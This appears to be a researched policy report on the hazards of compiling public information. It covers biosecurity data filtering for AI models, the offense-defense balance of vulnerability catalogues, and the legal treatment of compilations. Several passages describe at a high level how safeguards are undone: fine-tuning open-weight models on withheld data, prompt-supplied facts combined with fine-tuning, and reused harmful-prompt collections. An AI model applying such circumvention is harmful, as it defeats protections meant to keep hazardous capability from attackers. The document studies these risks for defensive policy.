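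Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made more difference as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on everything, but by only 0.071 for models trained without them. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by about 0.23.

Retroviruses accounted for most of the damage, and the scores for two other viral families barely changed. When the team removed only some viruses, the models got worse mostly at those viruses. Removing more data also had diminishing returns. At the second-largest size, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but the increase in error on viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large.

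These results suggest that a model cannot easily make up for one missing viral family by learning from the others. That is encouraging for people who want to restrict a narrow set of data, as the five-level scheme for pathogen data would. However, the team trained each model only once and used a single type of model, which is relatively weak on viruses to begin with. The team also tested predictions about proteins, and nobody yet has a way to convert those scores into a risk of harm.

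### Putting the data back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on data its developers left out. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested how much capability this would restore in Evo 2. They fine-tuned one copy on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on those of viruses that infect only bacteria. They published the results but withheld their code and some details of the method.

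They first measured how well each model predicted the next letter in the genomes of 12 human viruses that neither fine-tuned copy had been trained on. The measure, called perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so random guessing would score 4, and lower scores are better. The median score was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the copy trained on human viruses. All three scores were close to that of random guessing, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant.

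The second test was to identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade the immune system. None of the copies had trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, while the original and the control did no better than chance. A tool built for the task scored 0.8.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls the recovered ability "modest" but concludes that leaving data out is not enough protection alone. Both judgements seem right. On this task, the fine-tuned model added little to what people could already do with the specialist tool. But Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that Evo 2 could process at once, which may have limited its performance, and they did not test whether it could design new sequences.

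Maiwald and colleagues got a much fuller recovery with their protein models, restoring almost all of the lost performance by training them further on the missing viral proteins. The cost rose with model size, but they estimated it at under $80 of computing time even for the largest model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that, for open-weight models, excluding public data from training slows or deters attackers but does not stop them.

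The $80 does not include the cost of finding and cleaning the data. Maiwald and colleagues thought this omission was reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases, but warned that it might not be for other kinds of data. This is probably where compiling matters most, because if a clean data set already exists, nobody has to make one first, and restoring the ability costs little more than the computing.

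The team did not release the viral sequences it had removed, although all of them came from public sources. This shows that researchers who work on the problem are sometimes unwilling to publish a compilation of public data. The decision was a precaution, so it is not evidence that the file would have been dangerous.

### Hazardous knowledge in ordinary text

The models above learn from biological sequences, while chatbots learn mainly from text, where hazardous facts may appear in a textbook, a news story or a forum post. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing such text from the training data would prevent a language model from learning those facts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, mostly on web pages.

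To decide what to remove, O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 biology papers on sensitive topics that had been compiled for WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge. They used software to extract about 6,200 technical terms from these papers. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8% to 9% of the training documents.

The filter was crude. Its terms included "bioinformatics", and in one check, more than half of the documents that the term list flagged were not really about the target topics. The team also dropped 405 of the WMDP biology questions from its multiple-choice test because three other models could guess the answers from the answer choices alone.

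| Test | No filter | Strictest filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Sensitive biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | About 25% |
| General knowledge, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | Varies by test |

The filter removed much of what the model knew about sensitive biology and almost nothing else that the team measured. The unfiltered model answered 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, although nobody had given it a special collection of sensitive biology. It learned from web text, with a larger share of academic papers and other reference material in the last stage of training. A model can therefore pick up some of this knowledge without a dedicated compilation. But WMDP leaves out the most dangerous details, so the result may not apply to them.

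#### Supplying the facts in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. A second safeguard, added after training, made the models much worse at using the abstract, but it failed when the team both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstract.

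A user could paste a ready-made compilation into a prompt to supply the facts that the developer had removed, and would not need to train anything. A compilation could therefore undo some of the benefit of filtering even if every item in it were public.

However, the test was easy, because its questions were written so that a non-expert could answer them by reading the abstract. The results show that a filtered model can find an answer on the page, but not that it can combine a hundred papers into something useful. These models could also process only about 1,500 words at a time, enough for an abstract but not a large compilation. Current models can take in far more text and reason about it much better, so the experiment probably understates what they could do with a compilation.

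O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the source could also read it, which limits how much the model adds. This is true of a simple fact, but less so of a technical paper that a novice can't follow without help.

They also suggest a way for developers to take advantage of this weakness. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could train it without hazardous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for users it trusted. The company could then control who used the compilation, as managed access is meant to do, without maintaining two different models.

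#### Is the data the expensive part?

The filtered language models resisted further training for longer than models with other safeguards. Restoring the capability lost to filtering took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the WMDP papers. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They suggest, based on the $200,000 spent on WMDP, that a dataset suitable for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If gathering the data cost $20,000 and training cost $50, a free compilation would save an attacker more than 99% of the total.

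That calculation probably exaggerates the saving. Much of the $200,000 may have paid for writing the questions, and the papers came from a public index of medical research. Nobody has published the cost of collecting the papers alone. An AI agent that searches the literature could also make collecting them cheaper, though someone would still have to decide which papers were useful.

People have to register to download WMDP, which suggests that its makers thought the collection deserved some protection. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld their data set of filtered documents.

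### Working out a fact from hints

Deleting every document that states a fact may leave others that hint at it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) used harmless facts in *Connecting the Dots* to test whether a model could work out what was missing. In one task, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. None of the statements named the city. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

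The other four tasks were similar. For example, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of numbers could describe the rule connecting them. The training data never included the questions the researchers later asked.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the rules, and the researchers warned that smaller models struggled most with complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. Treutlein and colleagues left open how far the ability would extend to harder problems.

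Both models are now very old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later experiments in which models could describe the behaviour that researchers had trained them to show, another case of inferring a general pattern from examples. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to cities and coins, but it doesn't measure how well the best current models can make such inferences.

The city task illustrates the mosaic effect, since each statement reveals very little but together they identify Paris. Like Campbell and colleagues' chemistry test, it is also a reason to be cautious about relying on deletion.

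It is less clear that the hints were scattered. The training data consisted entirely of statements of the same kind, about 5,000 for each of five cities. That is closer to a compilation than to the web, where a distance from Paris might appear once among thousands of pages about other things. The researchers did not mix the hints into ordinary text to test when the model would stop learning from them.

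There is therefore no sharp line between scattered and compiled data for a model. The effect probably depends on how many hints there are, how consistent they are and how much unrelated material surrounds them. A web collection can contain enough hints for a model to draw conclusions about a popular subject but too few for an obscure one. Compiling the hints on the obscure subject could then let the model draw conclusions about it too, even if no single hint looks sensitive.

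The hints also have to determine the answer. A few distances are enough to locate a city on a map, but proteins from one viral family apparently reveal much less about another. That may be why Maiwald and colleagues found that their models did not make up for the missing families. Treutlein and colleagues' result gives more reason to worry about facts that can be deduced from public information than about facts that someone has to measure.

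### Gathering data and labelling them

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes high-quality biological data as a strategic national asset. It explains that data become much more useful to AI once they are machine-readable and labelled with their context. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post about the report's data chapter, summarises the chapter's finding that well-curated data sets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

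AlphaFold, the best-known success of AI in biology, came from one of those areas. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and its developers trained it on about 200,000 structures that laboratories had determined and added to a shared database over several decades. Most biological data are more fragmented and come in inconsistent formats.

Viruses are a good example of the shortage. Public databases contain millions of viral sequences, but few are linked to detailed measurements of how well the virus infects cells, causes disease or evades immunity. This gives some reason to worry about compiling old data, because it can fill the gap where measurements already exist in scattered papers. Measurements that nobody has made would still require new laboratory work.

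The National Academies also doubted that anyone could pick out the risky data in advance. Researchers can't easily tell which parts of a data set cause a model to make a particular prediction, so the main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which the report expected to hinder research. In the filtering experiments, models lost little ability outside the target subjects, which is mildly reassuring. But filtering removes the ability to predict how viruses behave, which is also useful for designing vaccines.

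The National Academies and the people who want to restrict pathogen data both think labelled data are especially valuable, but they disagree about what to do with such data. The National Academies wants the US government to pay for more public, AI-ready data sets, while the five-level scheme would put the strictest limits on a few viral data sets.

#### Which experiments separate the two

Most of the evidence shows what happens when data are present or absent, not what happens when someone cleans or labels them.

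| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | Whether a clean database included viral proteins | Presence |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | Whether training text included sensitive biology | Presence |
| Black and colleagues | Which viruses a model saw in further training | Presence |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Which uniform hints a model saw | Inference from gathered hints |
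| Maiwald and colleagues, labelled data | Whether a model also saw laboratory measurements | Labels, in part |

The last experiment in the table comes closest to measuring the effect of labels. Maiwald and colleagues further trained their largest model without viral proteins in its training data on measurements of how mutations affected other proteins. Its average score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The model trained on viral proteins, but on no measurements, scored roughly 0.26.

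On these tests, labels from non-viral proteins recovered 63% of the performance the model had lost by being trained without viral proteins. On a second set of viral tests, they recovered 33%. Labels therefore seem to matter a good deal, even when they don't describe viruses. They did not fully replace the missing sequences, because the model trained with viral proteins still scored 0.091 higher when given the same labels. The experiment also added new information, whereas a compiler who cleans up existing papers adds much less.

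There is also evidence that raw sequences can be enough. Chan and colleagues describe how scientists used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA sequences, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked in the laboratory. The scientists started from a small, well-known virus, and Chan and colleagues say no published study has yet shown AI designing a working new human pathogen.

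A harmless experiment could directly measure the effect of cleaning data. Researchers could collect 5,000 web pages that give the melting points of ordinary substances in different units and with some mistakes. They would train one copy of a model without the pages, a second on the unedited pages, and a third on a single corrected table of the same facts. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of having the data, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of cleaning it.

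The answer would probably depend on the type of model. A language model can read a messy page, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* cites evidence that models can learn to give more weight to reliable sources, so they may clean up some of the data themselves. A protein model accepts only sequences, which someone has to extract from papers and format before the model can learn from them. If the experiment confirmed this, the case for restricting tidy data sets made for specialised biological models would be stronger than the case for restricting collections of ordinary text.

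## Do attackers or defenders gain more from published catalogues?

The third factual dispute is over whether attackers or defenders gain more from a published catalogue. A catalogue that helps attackers may still reduce harm overall if it helps defenders more. Similarly, a map of broken street lights could help a mugger, but it would also show the council which lights to mend.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offered a way to work out whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to a debate about GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 its developer, OpenAI, held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that attackers could easily build their own and that openness would help people prepare defences. Two master's students at Brown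 University replicated the model and published it to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that these arguments came from computer security, and asked whether they also applied to AI.

### Who can use the information, and who can fix the problem

Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could understand and apply it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone". Working code puts more people in this zone, because running a program takes less skill than writing one from a description.

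A compilation could help people who can use the information but would not have gathered it themselves. States are mostly outside this group, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned against judging a publication only by its effect on such capable attackers.

On the defenders' side, they asked whether defenders already knew about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix would spread. Software does well on the last two because programmers can often write a patch in a few weeks, and many computers install it automatically.

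Defenders gain little from published flaws in locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would be expensive and inconvenient. Defenders gain even less from published nuclear engineering, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

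Part of the framework is awkward for people who compile public results. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will publish soon, or that a paper adds little to the existing literature, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Kapoor and colleagues' method, by contrast, is to assess what one release adds to what is already available.

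Both approaches are useful. A compiler can't undo the publication of the original papers, so it makes sense to take those as given. But if fifty compilers each publish because their own table adds little to the other forty-nine, the tables together might add a lot. Like Kapoor and colleagues' method, the framework leaves out the wider benefits of publishing.

### Three kinds of list in software security

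Software security is the best-measured comparison because researchers can count flaws, attacks and repairs. It also has three kinds of list, which contain different amounts of information.

The CVE system lists publicly known security flaws and gives each one an identifier. It had covered about a quarter of a million flaws by 2023. An attacker who reads that a flaw exists does not necessarily learn how to exploit it.

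The second kind of catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The main one is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched in November 2021. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley) explains that, to be listed, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, credible evidence of exploitation, and a patch or another effective mitigation. CISA gets some of this evidence from industry and government partners, so the catalogue probably contains some new information as well as compiled information.

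The third is an archive of working exploits, such as Exploit DB or Metasploit. Defenders run the code to test their own systems, and attackers can run it to break into other people's.

| Kind of list | What it tells an attacker | What the attacker still needs | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | A weakness exists | A way to exploit it, and a target | Refusal rates by model |
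| Known exploited flaws | Attackers are using the weakness | A way to exploit it, and a target | Incident databases |
| Working exploits | How to use the weakness | A target | Collections of prompts that defeat safeguards |

Metasploit, the riskiest of the three, may also be a better guide for defenders than the KEV list. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared fixing every flaw on the KEV list with fixing every flaw in Metasploit. In the study's data, attackers exploited about 53% of the flaws on the KEV list, and the list covered 5.9% of all exploited flaws. For Metasploit, the figures were about 61% and 14.9%, but defenders would have had to fix almost twice as many flaws.

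Metasploit's success here may be partly due to attackers who exploited flaws because it provided the code. Defenders did not need that code to get the benefit the study measured. They could have used a list of the flaws Metasploit covers, alone, to decide equally well what to fix first.

### What happens after publication

Most flaws never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, or about 4%. Half of these exploits appeared within two days, but some took far longer, which raised the mean to 91 days. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, similarly found that most exploits appeared within a week of the patch.

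Attackers also act quickly. In its guidance to *BOD 22-01*, the order to federal agencies that accompanied the KEV catalogue, CISA estimated that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws. They used 42% of those on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. A catalogue published a month after disclosure would be too late to prompt the first attack on most of these flaws, but it could still help attackers who had not yet heard of them.

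These figures describe timing and can't show whether publication caused the attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) came closer to answering that question in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They compared flaws that the discoverer announced to everyone immediately ("full disclosure") with flaws first reported privately to the software maker or security companies ("limited disclosure"). They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Temple University's notes on the study.

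After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms. The effect was larger when many other flaws were being disclosed at the same time, possibly because attackers took advantage of overworked security staff. But attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham inferred that full disclosure had made defenders respond faster, so attackers moved on to other flaws.

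The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody assigned flaws to the two groups at random. The study used data on each flaw's characteristics, but discoverers may have been more likely to go public when they knew something the data did not record, such as that attacks had already begun. The alerts also measure attempted attacks rather than successful break-ins, and the same number of attempts could do more damage early on, when fewer firms have fixed the flaw.

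An invented example shows how publication can start attacks earlier and still reduce harm. Suppose 1,000 computers have a flaw. If nobody publishes it, attackers discover it on day 60, and defenders fix half of the remaining computers every 100 days. If somebody publishes it, attackers can use it from day 2. Exposure is the number of unfixed computers, summed over every day attackers can use the flaw.

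| Situation | Attackers can start | Time to fix half the computers | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | Day 60 | 100 days | About 95,000 computer-days |
| Publication, with faster repairs | Day 2 | 50 days | About 70,000 computer-days |
| Publication, with no change in repairs | Day 2 | 100 days | About 142,000 computer-days |

In this example, publication reduces exposure if it cuts the time to fix half the computers from 100 days to less than about 67. If nobody can fix the flaw, publication only gives attackers another 58 days to exploit it on every computer.

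Publishing working exploit code before a patch exists seems to help attackers more than defenders. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) analysed 473 exploited flaws and reported that attackers gained an average lead of 47 days when the exploit came before the patch. The early exploits did not make companies fix the flaws more urgently. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction v7* found that defenders were ahead most of the time when the patch came first, and lost most of that advantage when it did not.

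Kenna, the security company that supplied the data for at least one report in the series, *Prioritization to Prediction v6*, has a commercial interest in the subject. A bigger problem is that its definition of exploit code included code written by attackers, according to Duo. Some of the early exploits may therefore have come from attacks already under way rather than from researchers' publications.

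Kenna's result does not necessarily contradict Mitra and Ransbotham's. Telling people about a flaw can make them act faster if they can do something about it, but they can't install a patch until one is available.

### Does the list of exploited flaws speed up repairs?

Organisations fix flaws on the KEV list faster than other flaws. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) used the security company Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations. The median repair time was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others.

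Much of this gap may have other causes. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were in the most severe category, compared with 30% of the others. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, but listing made almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. CISA also lists only flaws that are under attack and have a fix available, and both conditions would tend to speed up repairs even if CISA published nothing.

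Goldstein and colleagues reported a much smaller gap, using CISA's data. Organisations repaired listed flaws an average of nine days faster, or 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The two sources studied different organisations, and one used averages while the other used medians. Neither gap is a good estimate of how much the list itself speeds up repairs.

Federal agencies provide somewhat better evidence, because CISA orders them to fix listed flaws by a deadline, while everyone else can read the same list and ignore it. Edwards found that agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations, a difference of about 15 percentage points. This suggests the order matters as well as the list, unless federal agencies were already faster. Overall, organisations met the deadline for only 40% of listed flaws. The scans behind these figures could detect only about a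 fifth of the flaws in the catalogue and mostly missed systems that were not exposed to the internet.

Organisations without a federal deadline may also have fixed listed flaws faster. Goldstein and colleagues reported that the share of listed flaws left exposed for at least 45 days fell by 72% in federal agencies and by 31% among the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. They did not report the change for unlisted flaws over the same period, so general improvements in security could explain part of both declines.

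An attacker who reads the KEV list usually has months to exploit the flaws on it, because defenders are slow to fix them. However, other attackers were already exploiting every flaw before it was listed. To find out which side gains more, researchers would need to know how many attackers started exploiting a flaw because it was listed, and how many defenders fixed it for that reason.

### AI and the time left for repairs

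Repairs have recently become slower. The telecoms company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 data breach report. CyberScoop reported that these organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Defenders seem to have fallen behind because they had more work, not because they put in less effort. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from the security company Qualys showing that the number of KEV-related flaws to fix in its data grew by 78%, from about 296 million to 527 million. Security teams closed a smaller share of these flaws than before, but the median time for those they did close stayed at nine days.

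Attackers may also be getting faster. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's researchers say AI has cut the time available for defence from months to hours. That probably exaggerates the change for the most attractive flaws, since in CISA's older figures, attackers already exploited half of all exploited flaws within two days of disclosure. AI may matter more for flaws that attackers used to exploit later or not at all.

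On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly but allowed them to defer lower-risk ones. Agencies have three days to fix the riskiest flaws, according to CyberScoop. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that CISA linked the change to AI's effect on the number of flaws people find and the time left to fix them.

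Simply publishing flaws sooner may not help much. *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that, for the most severe flaws, the average time from reserving an identifier to public disclosure had fallen to about 33 days in 2024, but the median repair still took 1,668 days. This is much longer than in Edwards's data, so the two studies probably measured different things, though both found long delays.

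AI could make a public list of flaws less useful to attackers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when told to do so. An attacker with a model like that has less need for a published list. Defenders, meanwhile, have more flaws to deal with and a greater need for a good list of priorities, so both changes favour publishing lists like KEV.

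The case for publishing catalogues does not extend to lists of unfixed flaws. Sistany argues that a software company's private record of confirmed but unfixed flaws is worth more to an attacker than its source code, because someone has already found, checked and rated the flaws. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible, and a public compilation of known weaknesses that nobody can repair would help attackers in a similar way.

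### Where AI differs from software

Fixing a software flaw usually means changing the software, but Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that AI misuse often takes advantage of ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. In one fraud, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can change.

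A detector for AI-generated voices or text could help, but attackers can train their systems to avoid it. Grover's developers, who built the model to generate fake news for research, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to catch. Even a good detector might be impractical if it required monitoring everyone's calls. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were writing about new methods and models, which give an attacker much more than a table of scores does.

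Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an AI catalogue depends on what kind of weakness it reveals. A software patch can remove a flaw entirely. The closest equivalent for AI is a company strengthening the safeguards on a model it hosts, but this is usually a less complete fix. In the AI Security Institute's comparison, experts still got past the better-protected system.

The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but people who want the old one can keep using it, and they may include attackers. A few software systems have a similar problem because patches are hard to install. This is often true in factories and power stations, and *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) found that only 13% of entries in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue offered an alternative to patching.

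Biological weaknesses can last even longer. Shevlane and Dafoe gave the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. If a data set shows how a virus could evade immunity, defenders may need years to develop and distribute a vaccine. Publishing the data could still be worthwhile if it helped scientists start sooner, but attackers would have much longer to use it than they have with a typical software flaw.

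Safety datasets can also help both attackers and defenders. People have reused public collections of harmful prompts to weaken models' safeguards, and developers can use the same collections to test whether their models refuse. The collections therefore resemble an exploit archive more than a list of flaws. A buyer needs only the test scores, but a developer may need the prompts to fix a model that fails to refuse.

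It is hard to observe whether attackers use AI catalogues. AI companies publish reports on people who misuse their models, but these rely largely on activity in the companies' own systems. A company cannot see that someone read a leaderboard and chose a competitor's model, and no company sees the prompts of someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Investigators are more likely to spot a reused dataset, because an attacker might paste recognisable prompts from it into a monitored model.

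A report of an attacker using a catalogue would not prove that the catalogue helped, since the attacker might have found a suitable model just as quickly without it. A record of what the attacker tried first would be more useful evidence, for example a search history showing several failed attempts with other models before they found the ranking.

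## How law and disclosure policy treat compilations

Long before AI leaderboards existed, governments had to decide whether a collection of harmless facts can be secret. Under some of their rules, it can be, even if no single fact in it is. Other rules exempt anything already public, no matter how much work went into gathering it.

### Secrets made from unclassified facts

The clearest American rule is section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's order on classified information. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not, and that association or relationship meets the order's usual standards for classification.

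The usual standards for classification are fairly demanding as written. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, including weapons of mass destruction and vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and must leave the information unclassified if there is significant doubt.

Suppose an air base publishes its canteen's weekly meal orders and, separately, the number of people posted there. Together, the figures might show how many people are away on a secret deployment, so officials could classify a document that combined them. They could not use section 1.7(e) to classify an index of the base's press releases, because an index saves time without revealing a new relationship.

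The rule therefore covers compilations that create a mosaic effect but not those that only shorten a search. Rankings are harder to classify. A table showing which of fifty systems is weakest reveals something that appears in no single report, so an official could argue that the rule covers it.

The order applies only to information that the US government owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for it, so it doesn't cover a university that compiles published AI results with its own money. But government contractors and grantees who create something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

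In July 2008 the US Navy told its officials to consider classifying compilations because of the large volume of data on its networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instruction, warned that the practice is easy to misuse because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification. That seems right, because an official has to guess what a reader would infer from a compilation, but can usually point to the sensitive sentence in a single report.

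### Court records in one place

The best-known legal defence of practical obscurity is the Supreme Court's decision in Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1989). Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records, to ask the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI kept summaries of arrests, charges and convictions for more than 24 million people, and many of those events were already on public record at courthouses or police stations.

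The Court rejected the journalists' argument that Medico had little privacy left to protect in facts that were already public. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and archives across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It added that if the summary had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for it.

The same could be said of an AI catalogue, since few people would use one if they could easily find the scores themselves. This shows that the catalogue saves effort, but it doesn't show that the difficulty of finding the scores was protecting anyone.

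The Court also relied on considerations that have no close equivalent for AI results. The exemption it applied protects personal privacy, which AI models don't have. The Court weighed Medico's privacy against the public's interest in learning how its government behaves, and thought his criminal record would reveal little about that. The public has a much stronger interest in a comparison of models' safeguards.

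The decision also covered only what the FBI had to hand over. It did not stop the journalists from visiting the courthouses and publishing their own summary. The Court had in mind records that were obscure because people had to travel and write letters to get them, while most AI results can be found with a web search.

### When collecting is a crime

British law goes further and can punish a private person for collecting information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to cover viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person meant to help a terrorist.

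Read literally, the offence would cover everyday documents such as train timetables, so the courts have narrowed it. In R v K (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a document must be likely to give practical assistance to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Propaganda that only encourages terrorism is not enough. In R v G (2009), the House of Lords, then the highest court, added that the information must by its very nature be designed to provide such assistance. This test excludes information that ordinary people use for everyday purposes, even if a terrorist could also use it.

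A person also has a defence if they had a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the Act has listed journalism and academic research as examples. Once a defendant presents enough evidence of an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it.

Section 58 has no exemption for public material. In R v Brown (2011), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had gathered material from the internet, including instructions for making explosives, and sold it on discs. He had not written the instructions, and his motive was profit. This is probably the closest any of these rules comes to punishing someone for compiling public items, but the items were hazardous on their own, so the case doesn't settle whether gathering harmless ones could be an offence.

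Section 58 would almost certainly not cover a table of AI benchmark scores, because a score gives no practical help with an attack. It might cover a collection of hazardous laboratory procedures, and the compiler would then have to rely on the research excuse. Like grading by content, the courts' test depends on what the document would help someone do.

### What export controls leave alone

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer abroad of technology with military uses, including information. But they do not apply to most "published" information, which means information available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. This includes information on a free website, in a library, or in a journal that anyone can buy.

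The exclusion for published information has a few exceptions, such as some encryption software and some files for making firearms, but none for compilations. Someone who gathers a hundred published papers and posts them online has only republished information the regulations already exclude. Separate rules still forbid Americans from knowingly supporting foreign weapons programmes, even with items that need no licence.

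This approach is easy to apply because a compiler only has to check where each item came from, but it doesn't account for what the compiler adds. If an expert corrected and reconciled the hundred papers, the corrections would be new. Emailing them privately to a colleague abroad could require a licence if they contained controlled technology. Posting them publicly would generally make them "published", and therefore excluded from control, because the exclusion is meant to protect open debate rather than measure danger.

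### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government tried to stop The Progressive, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article because of the information it combined. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had used public sources, interviews with scientists and tours of government facilities to work out what he believed was the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine planned to print the article to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons.

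The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government therefore did not need section 1.7(e) or a similar provision. It argued that even if the individual ideas were public, nobody had disclosed them together.

In United States v. Progressive, Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the publication of a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, and that building the bomb would take the resources of a state. But he thought some of the article's ideas were not public, and that it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He recognized that a mistaken ban would restrict free speech, but thought that mistakenly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war.

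The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled on the ban. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article appeared that November.

No higher court decided the main question, which was whether the government can constitutionally ban a private person's synthesis of public information. Hansen's letter doesn't clearly support either side. It suggests that other people could reach similar conclusions from open sources, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had. But Hansen wrote it in response to the case, after he had learned from the publicity what to look for. These events fit Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression well.

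Few compilations of AI results resemble Morland's article, and Congress has not declared any information about AI "born secret".

### Claims that are hard to refute

David Pozen, then a student at Yale Law School, made the standard criticism of mosaic claims in freedom of information cases in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article. He accepted the theory's basic idea but objected that agencies had used it to make claims nobody could disprove, especially after September 2001. An agency can always say that an unknown enemy might hold some other fact that would make the requested information harmful. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

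One case concerned a request for the names of people detained in the investigation of the September 2001 attacks. The government argued that a full list would help terrorists work out how the investigation was going. In 2003 a federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one.

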